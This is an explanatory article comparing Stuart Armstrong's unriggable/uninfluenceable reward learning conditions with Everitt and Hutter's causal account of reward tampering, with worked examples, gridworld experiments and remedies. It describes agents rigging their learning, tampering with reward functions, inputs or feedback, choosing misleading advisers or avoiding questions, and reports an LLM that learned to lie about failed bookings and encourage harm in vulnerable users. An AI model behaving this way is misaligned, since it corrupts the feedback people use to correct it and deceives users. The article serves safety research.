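# Stuart Armstrong's comparison of reward learning and reward tampering formalisms

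## Background: agents that learn their goal while pursuing it

Stuart Armstrong published a short technical post comparing the reward learning and reward tampering formalisms on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, on 21 May 2020. Both formalisms are mathematical accounts of the danger that an AI agent that learns its goal from people while pursuing it may steer what it learns towards something easier to achieve. Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had developed one with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, and Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, of DeepMind and the Australian National University, had developed the other.

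Both accounts belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical score. A reward function determines the score, and the agent's task is to maximise the total. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as an easy case, where the reward is zero until the game ends, then −1, 0 or 1 for a loss, draw or win. A reward function for a self-driving car is harder to specify. The designer can reward arrival at the right address and subtract points for accidents and traffic offences, but anything missing from that list does not affect the score.

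Hand-written lists of what an agent should be rewarded for tend to leave things out. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result. Designers usually respond by patching the reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how a designer starts with a simple reward function that seems about right, sees the agent score well through some simple behaviour that nobody intended, adds a requirement, and tries again. Many researchers have since turned to having the agent learn the reward function from people.

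### When feedback becomes a target

People can teach a reward function in many ways, such as demonstrating the task, giving verbal instructions, or advising on particular moves. In one common version, the user repeatedly picks the better of two stretches of the agent's behaviour, and a program then searches for a reward function that explains as many of those choices as possible.

Ordinarily, an agent learns its reward function before it starts to act, so it cannot influence the judgments it learns from. But the reward function is then fixed, and as with a handwritten one, the agent may find an exploit that the user didn't think to rule out. Keeping the user involved while the agent works allows for correction. Everitt and Hutter give this as the advantage of what they call online reward modelling, in which the agent learns and acts over the same period.

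An agent whose score depends on what people will tell it can raise that score either by doing the task well as they would describe it or by changing the description. The forum post *Rigged reward learning* gives the example of a domestic robot with a switch that determines whether it earns reward for tidying or for cooking. The human is supposed to choose the setting, but cooking brings in more expected reward, so the robot may set the switch to "cook" itself or influence the human to do so.

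The interference can be subtler. Armstrong and colleagues describe an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user types it correctly. The algorithm's best move is to tell the user the password. They add that people have biases and inconsistencies that an agent might exploit, even by accident. None of these cases involves hostility. In this literature, an agent has an "incentive" to do something only in the sense that doing it helps to raise whatever the agent maximises.

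Two instructions from the same paper show what goes wrong. Suppose someone switches on an agent and tells it to maximise the reward written in a certain envelope an hour ago. If the agent properly follows that instruction, all is well, because it can find out what was written but can't change it, even by putting a different note in the envelope. Suppose instead that the agent is told to maximise the reward that will be written in the envelope in an hour's time. The agent could then presumably write the note itself, and so choose which reward it has to maximise.

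To use invented numbers, suppose there are two candidate reward functions, an easy one under which the agent can score 10 and a hard one under which it can score 1. Before reading the note in the old envelope, the agent thinks the two are equally likely. It then does what the note requires, so its expected score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. With the future envelope, it writes down the easy function itself and scores 10. Forging the note gains it nothing if the humans would have written the easy function anyway and 9 points if they would have written the hard one, for an average gain of 4.5 points.

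Designers cannot always rely on an earlier statement of the goal, because it cannot contain corrections to mistakes that people notice later. The agent learns online so that it can receive those corrections.

### Words and symbols

To say exactly when learning has gone wrong in this way, one needs a notation for everything that passes between the agent and the world. Armstrong and colleagues divide time into n steps. At each step the agent takes an action, a, and receives an observation, o. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history:

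hₘ = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₘoₘ

A history that runs to the last step, hₙ, is a complete history. The empty history, h₀, is where everything starts.

The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses its next action given the history. A policy may involve chance, so it takes the form of a probability for each action, P(a | hₘ, π), where the bar means "given". The environment, μ, does the same job for the other side of the exchange: it gives the probability of each next observation once the agent has acted, P(o | hₘa, μ). Put a policy and an environment together and every history has a definite probability, which comes from multiplying along the steps:

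P(hₘ | π, μ) = P(a₁ | h₀, π) × P(o₁ | h₀a₁, μ) × … × P(aₘ | hₘ₋₁, π) × P(oₘ | hₘ₋₁aₘ, μ)

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a prior, ξ, which is its initial probability distribution over the possible environments. In the example of the old envelope there would be two of them, one with the easy function in the envelope and one with the hard function, at ½ each. As the history grows, the agent updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence:

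P(μ | hₘ, ξ) = P(hₘ | μ) × P(μ | ξ) / P(hₘ | ξ)

Here P(hₘ | μ) is the probability of the observations, taking the agent's actions as given. The policy no longer appears in the formula, which is correct because the agent's evidence about the envelope's contents is what it reads inside, not its decision to open the envelope.

A reward function, R, assigns a number to each complete history. This covers rewards that arrive step by step, which can be added up into a total, and games like chess, which are scored only at the end. Armstrong and colleagues call the link from experience to goal the learning process, ρ. It is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history, P(R | hₙ, ρ).

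"Any rule" is meant literally. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language introduction to the paper, Armstrong concedes that ρ covers things few people would call learning, such as an AI writing down its own reward function and then adopting it. He also gives an example of how hard it can be to distinguish such things from learning by form alone. Someone tosses a coin and leaves it on a rock. You have to say which side will be showing in two hours, and you may visit the coin for a few minutes in one hour. You begin at fifty-fifty and plan to update on the last side you see. This has a prior and an update on evidence, as ordinary inference does, but you are free to turn the coin over during the visit, and the prior and the update rule are the same if you do.

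### How to read a causal graph

The probabilities alone do not show what can affect what, so both groups also draw causal graphs. Each node in a causal graph stands for something that can vary, and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop, so when an agent and its surroundings repeatedly affect each other, the graph has separate nodes for each time step. An action can then affect the next state, which can affect the next action.

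The main rule for reading such a graph is that, as Everitt and Hutter put it, a decision can affect only what lies downstream of it. An agent can influence something only if a path of arrows leads to it from one of the agent's actions, however capable the agent is.

In the graph for the old envelope, one chain of arrows runs from the writer to the note, then to the reward function, and then to the reward. Another runs from the agent's actions to events in the world, and then to the reward. The actions have to affect the reward, or the agent would have no reason to act, but they don't affect the reward function. The graph for the future envelope adds an arrow from the agent's actions to the note, so the actions can also affect the reward function.

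Armstrong and colleagues draw their general case in the same way. Arrows run from the policy to every action and from the environment to every observation. The actions and observations make up the history, the history and ρ together determine the reward function, and the reward function applied to the history gives the reward. The diagram uses plate notation, which shows the repeated step once inside a rectangle instead of n times. In the general case, the agent's own choices can affect the reward function through the history, so some further condition is needed to make the process safe.

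In these diagrams, a missing path rules out influence, but a path that is present only allows it, because the probabilities attached to the nodes may be such that the path has no effect. For example, Everitt and Hutter mention that a system may have a path from feedback to reward and still ignore the user's feedback entirely. They also say that most of their diagrams represent both the world and the agent's beliefs about it. The agent need not be omniscient for this. It only has to understand the general structure, which they expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to do whether or not its designers want it to.

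### Who wrote what, and when

Armstrong had already studied this problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), where he argued that an agent's learning of its future values conflicts with following its current ones, and that this conflict motivates the agent to manipulate how its values are selected. He also gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

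The account developed in a series of forum posts in June 2017. In *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, Armstrong (2017) introduced the notation for work in progress with Leike and Orseau. When a commenter asked how it differed from the formalism of an earlier paper, Armstrong answered that it added nothing, that "all these formalisms are pretty similar", and that the choice depended on the intended audience. The posts discussed two faults. An agent might push its learning towards a favoured reward function, which Armstrong first called bias and later renamed rigging because "bias" already had too many meanings. An agent might also influence its learning without favouring any outcome on average.

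The 2017 definition of learning free from influence rested on the initial state. In that version the environment passes through hidden states, which the agent never sees directly, beginning from a state s₀ that chance selects. A learning process is *initial-state determined* if some rule f assigns probabilities to reward functions given s₀ alone, and all the agent's uncertainty about its reward function comes from uncertainty about s₀:

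P(R | h) = the sum, over possible initial states s, of P(s₀ = s | h) × f(R | s)

Armstrong then called a process uninfluenceable if it is initial-state determined, either in the environment as described or in a counterfactually equivalent one. A counterfactually equivalent environment is roughly a redescription of the original that preserves what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

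The redescription clause covers cases where an agent can either wait for a human to confirm the correct reward function or randomise its reward with a coin toss, and both options give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If only the human's answer counts, one can redescribe the environment so that the answer was already settled in the initial state and waiting just reveals it, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the coin toss counts too, the redescription fails, because a single initial fact would have to fix the reward function whichever option the agent chose. The coin would then have to agree with what the human would have said, but in the original environment the two are independent. Yet an agent that tosses the coin, perhaps to avoid waiting, replaces the human's decision without changing the odds.

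Everitt and Hutter's paper on reward tampering followed in August 2019. Reward tampering is an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, which they represent as a path in a causal diagram. They discuss "uninfluenceable reward modeling" and credit the idea partly to a forthcoming paper by Armstrong, Leike and others. That paper, *Pitfalls*, came out in April 2020 and appeared in the proceedings of that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It no longer has a hidden initial state; instead, the environment μ as a whole supplies the fact for the agent to learn. Armstrong and colleagues cite the tampering paper in turn and thank Everitt, who had already worked with Leike, Orseau and Legg on a 2017 paper about simple test environments for AI safety.

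Armstrong published *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020) a month after *Pitfalls*. In it, he calls the tampering paper "conceptually similar" and adapts a graph from its August 2019 version. In March 2021 Everitt and Hutter, joined by Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, published an expanded version of the tampering paper, in which they thank Armstrong. In April 2021 Armstrong returned to the relation between the two conditions in *Pitfalls* in another post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*.

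The groups exchanged ideas so often that some resemblance between their theories was to be expected, but they start from different questions. Armstrong and colleagues ask whether an agent's policy can influence what a learning process concludes, or whether the process amounts to finding out a fact. Everitt and Hutter ask whether a whole agent design contains a path from the agent's actions, through the feedback, to its reward. In his post, Armstrong asks whether these are two theories or one theory in two notations. If they are one, any result about riggable learning is also a result about feedback tampering, and a design that passes one test passes the other. Otherwise, a design could pass one test and fail the other.

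## Armstrong's account: when a learning process can be rigged or influenced

Because a learning process ρ can be any rule, forging the note in the envelope counts as learning just as much as reading it does. Armstrong and colleagues add two conditions to distinguish such cases. Unriggability requires that no policy can shift the reward function the agent should expect, on average, to end up with. Uninfluenceability is stricter and requires the agent to be learning a fact about its environment.

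### The two conditions

One can average two reward functions by averaging their numbers, history by history. An agent that ends up equally unsure between R and R′ has the expected reward function ½R + ½R′. In general:

e(hₙ) = the sum, over reward functions R, of P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R

Partway through, at some history hₘ, the agent can only forecast e, and its forecast may depend on what it plans to do. The process is *unriggable* for the prior ξ if, at every hₘ, the quantity

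the sum, over complete histories hₙ, of P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(hₙ)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

*Learning and manipulating learning* connects unriggability to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that your average belief after looking must equal your belief before looking. Suppose a tossed coin determines the reward function. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain and one that doesn't look stays at fifty-fifty, but the expected reward function is the same even mixture either way. An agent that turns the coin to heads changes the mixture. An unriggable process rules this out, but still lets the agent choose how much to learn, if anything.

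Uninfluenceability brings in a second rule, η, which assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment instead of the history. The agent never sees the environment μ directly, so it has to combine η with its updated beliefs about μ. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some η satisfies

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = the sum, over environments μ, of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

for every reward function and every complete history. The agent's actions still affect what it finds out, but in the causal graph no path runs from the policy to the reward function.

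Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. We can show this by averaging the right-hand side over the histories that a policy might produce. The η term doesn't depend on the history, so only the agent's belief in each μ needs averaging. By conservation of expected evidence, that average equals the agent's present belief, P(μ | hₘ, ξ), so the result is the same for every policy.

### A child asks for career advice

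The running example in *Pitfalls* is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, mother or father, and takes the answer as final. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whatever happens. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the father's. The example varies only the child's prior. The learning process stays the same, but which conditions it meets depends on that prior.

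Suppose first that the parents always agree, and that BB and DD each have probability ½. Then η assigns the banker function to BB and the doctor function to DD, and asking either parent reveals which world the child is in, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Now suppose that all four environments are equally likely. Each parent has a ½ chance of saying "banker", so the expected reward function is ½ banker + ½ doctor whomever the child asks, and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, which Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction. Assume that a suitable η exists. If the mother says "banker", the child is left with BB and BD, equally likely, and is certain of the banker function. The probabilities that η gives to "banker" in those two environments must then average 1, so both must be 1. But if the father says "doctor", the child is left with BD and DD and is certain of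 the doctor function, so η must also give "doctor" probability 1 in BD, which is a contradiction. When the parents disagree, the environment alone doesn't determine the right career, because it also depends on which parent the child asks.

Finally, suppose the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother yields the banker function and a score of 10, and asking the father yields the doctor function and a score of 1. The process is riggable because the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

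### How far unriggability falls short

With four equally likely environments, the process is unriggable only because BD and DB happen to have exactly the same probability, as Armstrong pointed out in April 2021. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker". Only BB and BD remain, and they are equally likely. Asking the mother is now worth 10 and asking the father 5.5, so the process has become riggable. Extra information will usually make the process riggable unless something links the parents' answers.

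Armstrong used a ghost to tie the parents' answers together. The ghost has its own opinion about the right career, and it possesses whichever parent the child asks and answers through them. There are now two possible environments, one for each opinion. If they are equally likely, every answer has the same probability as before, whichever parent the child picks. But this process is uninfluenceable, because the ghost held its opinion before anyone asked. It is also stable, because reading the ghost's diary changes what the child should expect from both parents equally. The same would be true without a ghost if the parents had agreed on an answer in advance.

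Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process that has the same expected reward function after every history, possibly using a larger set of environments that gives the same probabilities for observations. The same policies are then optimal for both processes. The construction works because there are usually far more deterministic environments than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom to choose η so that the averages match.

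The result can look strange. For the four equally likely environments, one solution is:

- BB: 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor
- DD: 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker
- BD and DB: 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor

If the mother says "banker", the child averages the entries for BB and BD and gets the banker function. But the entries include 3/2 banker minus 1/2 doctor, which no parent recommended. The environments can be odd too. In a variant, both parents write down their answers, the child chooses one, and then both answers are revealed. Here the construction adds twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice alters what the parents have already written. Their effects cancel out in the probabilities of what the child sees. So the theorem shows that the two conditions are equivalent for predicting behaviour, but not that an unriggable process tracks anything real.

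A chess example shows what can go wrong as a result. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play. On heads it plays white and earns 1 if white wins; on tails it plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Either way, it has a ½ chance of getting each reward function, so the average is unchanged and the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent can earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

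### Accepting a sure loss

When a learning process is riggable, an agent may accept a penalty for the chance to steer it. Suppose the child, who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", incurs a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function applies.

| | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

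Asking the father gives 1 more reward than asking the mother under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because her answer makes the banker function the one that determines its reward. It expects a reward of 9 if it asks her and 1 if it asks the father.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does it. If every policy leads to the same expected reward function, a policy that is sure to do better under each candidate reward function also does better overall, so the agent prefers it.

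For every riggable process, by contrast, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent accept a sure loss. A relabelling replaces the reward functions that the process can output with others, in a way that preserves averages, and changes nothing else. The proof starts from the last point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. It uses a relabelling under which every candidate gives exactly 1 less reward after a than after a′, but the expected function that a leads to gives 1 after a, while the one that a′ leads to gives 0 after a′. The agent therefore picks a, although every candidate gives a higher reward for a′. A riggable process may never cause such a loss with its original reward functions. Without the penalty, for instance, the child loses nothing by asking its mother.

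### The counterfactual repair

*Pitfalls* also offers a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In the envelope example, someone could tell the agent to maximise the reward that would have been written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but the forgery is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained if the agent had stayed off.

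In the general version, the designer picks a default policy π and defines a new rule:

P(R | η_π, μ) = the sum, over complete histories hₙ, of P(hₙ | π, μ) × P(R | hₙ, ρ)

For each environment, one works out what the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed the default policy. The answer depends only on the environment, so the agent's actual behaviour can't change it. Everitt and Hutter have their own version of counterfactual learning.

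The same idea helps with a plan that sounds careful but is riggable. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one honest and one a liar. It plans to identify the honest guard and, once sure, to take that guard's word. Suppose it is almost sure that the red guard is honest and will say "cake", but death would be easier to maximise. Then it does better to stop investigating or to take control of the guard. The counterfactual version uses the answer the honest guard would have given if the AI had asked immediately.

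The repair requires the designer to choose the default policy and define terms such as "asking" and "parent". If the default is to ask the mother, her answer is correct by definition, whatever the father thinks. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a problem because the reason for learning online was to let people make corrections. Designers still have that reason, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests continual learning from a designer's feedback as a way to reduce the risks of a reward function specified once at the start.

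### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues demonstrate these faults in a working agent by putting the parents example on a grid of twelve squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. Entering a parent's square counts as asking. Unlike the child, this agent can also choose not to ask, which leaves its reward function an even mixture of the two.

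The experiments compare a standard agent, which uses this process unchanged, with a counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to go straight to the mother. The counterfactual agent therefore treats whatever career she would name as correct, and the "true" scores below use the same standard. Both agents learn by Q-learning, a common algorithm that gradually estimates the value of each action in each situation. Each setup had 1,000 runs.

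| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its nominal score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
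| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but its reward function doesn't change until she says it. The agent spends four extra turns asking a pointless question. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so this is a sure loss of the kind the theorem describes.

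In the second setup, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", and asking would earn it a reward of at most 1. By not asking, it keeps the even mixture and collects half of the banker's 10, minus 0.1 for the move, but achieves nothing by the standard of what both parents want.

In the third process, which is unriggable, the agent asks the nearer parent. Half the time the father disagrees with the mother, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3. This result depends on treating the mother as correct. If the experimenters had chosen the father, the standard agent's 5.2 would also have been its true score. The refusal to ask is stronger evidence of a fault, because the parents agree in the setup where it occurs.

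One could work out all these policies by hand, but the experiments show that an ordinary learning algorithm arrives at them without anyone programming it to avoid questions. They can't show how often such behaviour would appear in larger systems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes its own small examples as "proofs of existence" of failure, and that description fits these experiments too.

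Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one task, when its attempts to book a ticket failed and the user couldn't see this, the model learned to lie and say the booking had gone through. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it for this, even when they were only 2% of users, and to treat the others normally. These results support the general worry that training on feedback can teach a system to manipulate the people who give the feedback. They don't test Armstrong's two conditions, because the approval was itself the reward and the training didn't involve learning which reward function was right.

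### Holtman's objection

Koen Holtman, a computing scientist who works on AI safety, argued in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* that a process can meet these conditions and still encourage manipulation. For example, a reward function could measure how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and a learning process could assign that function probability 1 after every history. No policy can change what the agent learns, so the process is unriggable. It is also uninfluenceable, since η can assign the same function to every environment. Yet the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

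Holtman would still like agents to have the property, but he thinks this line of mathematics is "most likely a dead end" for preventing manipulation. He suggests adding constraints based on a causal model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, such as Everitt and Hutter's diagrams. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) takes a related approach, in which the agent chooses the best action for a deliberately altered model of the world and then performs it in the real one. Holtman uses this to design an agent whose reward function people can improve through an input terminal, and the design suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

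The objection is correct, but *Pitfalls* doesn't claim otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues say they are judging only the learning process, not the agent's reward function or behaviour. They limit the claim because any learning process can be replaced by a single reward function that gives each complete history the score the agent would expect after learning from it. In the parents example, this function gives a reward of 10 for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor". An agent that has this function from the start, and knows what each parent will say, asks its mother just as the rigging child does. But its learning process is uninfluenceable, because it has nothing to learn. Every riggable process can be replaced in this way, so neither unriggability nor uninfluenceability can guarantee good behaviour.

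It doesn't help either if the fixed reward function records what a person really wanted at the outset. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he isn't pursuing it and would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that optimises for his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. The assistant changes Derek's preferences, but its own reward function never changes, so it passes both of Armstrong's tests.

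## Everitt and colleagues' account: tampering as a causal path to reward

Armstrong's two conditions apply only to the learning process. In the August 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter also examine the rest of the agent, including how it plans and what its reward depends on. They draw each design as a causal influence diagram and look for paths by which the agent could gain reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

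### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node. Square decision nodes represent the agent's actions, and diamond-shaped utility nodes represent the rewards whose sum it maximises. The ordinary chance nodes are round and represent events. Dotted arrows into a decision node are information links. They show what the agent knows when it chooses, and its policy can depend only on that information.

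An agent can have an incentive to influence a node X only if a path leads from one of its actions through X to a reward.

The agent's incentive to influence X also depends on whether the paths from X to reward pass through the agent's own later actions. If they all do, the agent can gain only by making X more informative. A ship's navigator benefits from an accurate compass, but not from one that always points towards the home port, because the compass affects the voyage only through the navigator's steering. If some path bypasses the agent's later actions, the agent may gain by giving X a particular value. Everitt and Hutter call the incentive to do so a tampering incentive.

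Taken literally, the definition also covers the agent's ordinary work, since a robot that earns reward for delivering diamonds has an incentive to change where the diamonds are. So people have to decide which paths are acceptable. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's plain-language account of the paper, colours the paths the agent is meant to use green and the others red.

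A causal diagram can rule out a tampering incentive but can't prove that one exists. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum score, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the diagram contains a path from tampering to reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore write that a standard agent "may" have a tampering incentive, but that a repaired agent has none.

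The proof of absence also depends on the diagram being right. Some of their arguments assume that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's behaviour. This assumption is false if others can read the function and respond to it, as they might when deciding whether to sign a contract with the agent.

### What an agent can tamper with

Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward without changing the process that computes it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets for points while crashing into other boats. This was gaming because the agent left the scoring rules as the designers had written them. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. An agent could in principle use this bug to rewrite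 the score, which would be tampering.

The paper divides tampering into three kinds:

- **Reward function tampering:** the agent changes the program that calculates its reward, for example by hacking the computer that runs it.
- **Input tampering:** the agent misleads that program about the state of the world, for example by gluing a picture in front of its camera.
- **Feedback tampering:** the agent influences the human feedback that trains its reward function. In one invented case, a robot whose user trains it by pressing a button on its head bangs its head against a wall. In another, an AI that runs a city discovers that it can submit residents' preferences itself, and is soon approving all its own actions.

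To prevent reward function tampering, Everitt and Hutter recommend an agent that uses its current reward function to judge the future states it expects from each plan. Changing the function later gains the agent nothing by its current standard. Everitt and colleagues tried this in a gridworld where the agent could push a word to make rocks earn reward instead of diamonds. Rocks were more plentiful, and a standard agent pushed the word and collected them. The agent that planned by its current reward function left the word alone, so it earned less observed reward but collected more diamonds. Feedback tampering is harder to fix because the user's feedback is supposed to change the reward function.

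### How feedback reaches the reward

Everitt and Hutter analyse feedback tampering by separating three things. The state, S, is what the agent is rewarded for, such as the positions of the rocks and diamonds. The data, D, are the user's feedback. The user's reward function, Θ*, describes what the user really wants, and the agent never observes it directly.

The standard design uses a *naive reward model*, written RM. This is a fixed rule that turns feedback into a reward function and takes the feedback at face value. At time t, the agent's reward function and reward are:

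Θₜ = RM(D₁, …, Dₜ)

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The semicolon separates the state that the agent gets a score for from the reward function that scores it. The user's wishes affect the feedback, but so does the state, because the feedback depends on where the agent is and what it has done to its surroundings, including the user. Two kinds of path therefore lead from an action to a later reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

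A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂

On the first path the agent improves the state, and on the second it changes the standard that people and the reward model apply to the state. People need some form of the second path to correct the agent, so the designer wants to remove the agent's reason to exploit it rather than the path itself.

### The expert and the fool

Everitt and Hutter's example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user may want rocks, diamonds, both or neither. The grid also contains an expert, who reports the user's wishes correctly, and a fool, who always reports that the user wants both. The naive reward model treats the report of whichever one the agent visits as correct.

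The arithmetic is easy in a simplified version that isn't in the paper. It has one rock and one diamond, travel carries no penalty, and each object counts once. The user is equally likely to want or not want each object, independently of the other. A wanted object is worth +1 to the user and an unwanted one −1. The agent delivers both objects after visiting the fool, but only what the user wants after visiting the expert.

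| What the user wants | Agent's observed reward after the fool | Value to the user after the fool | Both figures after the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the diamond | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the rock | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither object | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximises its observed reward visits the fool. It doesn't have to deceive or threaten anyone, only to choose whom to ask.

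The paper's numerical appendix gives a slightly different case with the same result. The agent starts with the expert's feedback and takes two actions. It always succeeds when it tries to gather rocks, but only a quarter of the time when it tries to gather diamonds. Each success earns 1 if it matches the latest feedback. The fool in this case always says "rock". Suppose the user wants diamonds and the expert has said so. Trying for diamonds twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then gathering a rock earns 1, but the user gets no diamonds.

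In both versions, asking the fool doubles the agent's expected reward and reduces the average value for the user to zero. In the appendix, the fool replaces a hard task with an easy one, whereas in the simplified version he makes unwanted objects count as wanted.

### Ignoring future feedback

One remedy is for the agent to plan by its current reward function, even though that function comes from feedback. This isn't enough if the agent foresees that later feedback will change its goal, because most such changes are bad by its current standard. Everitt and Hutter describe a variant of the grid in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to tell it their views. An agent that plans this way runs from both until one catches it, and then runs only from the other.

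A *TI-ignoring* agent (called "TI-unaware" in the 2019 paper) plans as if its current reward function would never change. TI stands for time-inconsistency, which here means pursuing different goals at different times. In the diagram of the agent's beliefs, no path leads from future feedback to the rewards it is planning for, so it has no incentive to seek, avoid or distort that feedback. When new feedback arrives, the agent updates its reward function and makes a new plan. This requires a second diagram for reality, in which feedback still changes what the agent will do.

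This is the simplest of the remedies, but because the agent is indifferent, it also won't protect the feedback channel. It won't repair a broken connection to the user, and it will walk across a switch that reverses its own goal if the shortest route goes that way. Everitt and Hutter also imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. Even if the agent can predict that its user will want only a million diamonds and will try to correct it after that, it starts the process because its current reward function values every diamond.

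The agent also has no reason to prefer the expert to the fool. Before it has any feedback, the naive reward model values both objects at 0, so the agent may wander until it meets the expert or the fool. The expert is easier to reach on the paper's grid, so the agent usually meets him first. Everitt and Hutter conclude that correct feedback must be much more likely than incorrect feedback, and that incorrect feedback must not be self-reinforcing. If a visit to the fool taught the agent to keep returning to him, one accidental visit could corrupt its goal permanently. They also say training the reward model should take priority over improving the agent's plans, so that the model learns to reject plans that would take control away from the user before the agent finds and adopts one.

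### Inferring what the user wants

*Uninfluenceable reward modelling* drops the naive reward model. The reward at each step is R(Sₜ; Θ*), so it depends directly on what the user wants. Because the agent can't observe Θ*, it has to infer it from the states and feedback by Bayes' rule:

P(Θ* | S, D) is proportional to P(Θ*) × P(D₁ | S₁, Θ*) × … × P(Dₘ | Sₘ, Θ*)

In the diagram, arrows from Θ* to reward replace the arrows from feedback to reward. No arrow leads into Θ*, so the agent can't influence it. The only paths from feedback to reward now pass through the agent's later actions, so the agent has an incentive to make the feedback more informative but not to make it favourable.

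In the simplified example, the agent knows that the fool will say "both" whatever the user wants. His answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so each object is still worth 0 on average. The expert's answer lets the agent deliver exactly what the user wants, which is worth 1, so the agent asks the expert. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, it also has a reason to keep the user able to give feedback, and to avoid irreversible steps that later feedback might show to be mistakes.

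All this depends on the likelihood, P(D | S, Θ*), which gives the probability of each piece of feedback in each state for each possible set of wishes. The designer has to specify it, including how people would respond after the agent had manipulated them. Within the model, the agent can't learn the likelihood from data, because it never observes Θ* and has nothing to check the feedback against.

Suppose the designer mistakenly treats the fool as being as reliable as the expert. The agent then expects either one to reveal the truth, and values a visit to either at 1. If the fool is closer, it may ask him and deliver both objects, which are worth 0 to the user on average. The agent has no tampering incentive, but the result for the user is the same as if it had. In Everitt and Hutter's version of this mistake, the agent may consult both people and average their answers. To limit the damage,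 they suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the likelihood alone, so that it doesn't resist correction.

### Asking what a safe policy would have heard

*Counterfactual reward modelling* keeps the naive reward model but uses the feedback people would have given if a policy known to be safe had been in control from the start. The designer chooses that policy, perhaps one trained in a closed simulation to below human ability, and the agent works out what the feedback would have been. Armstrong's repair with a default policy is similar.

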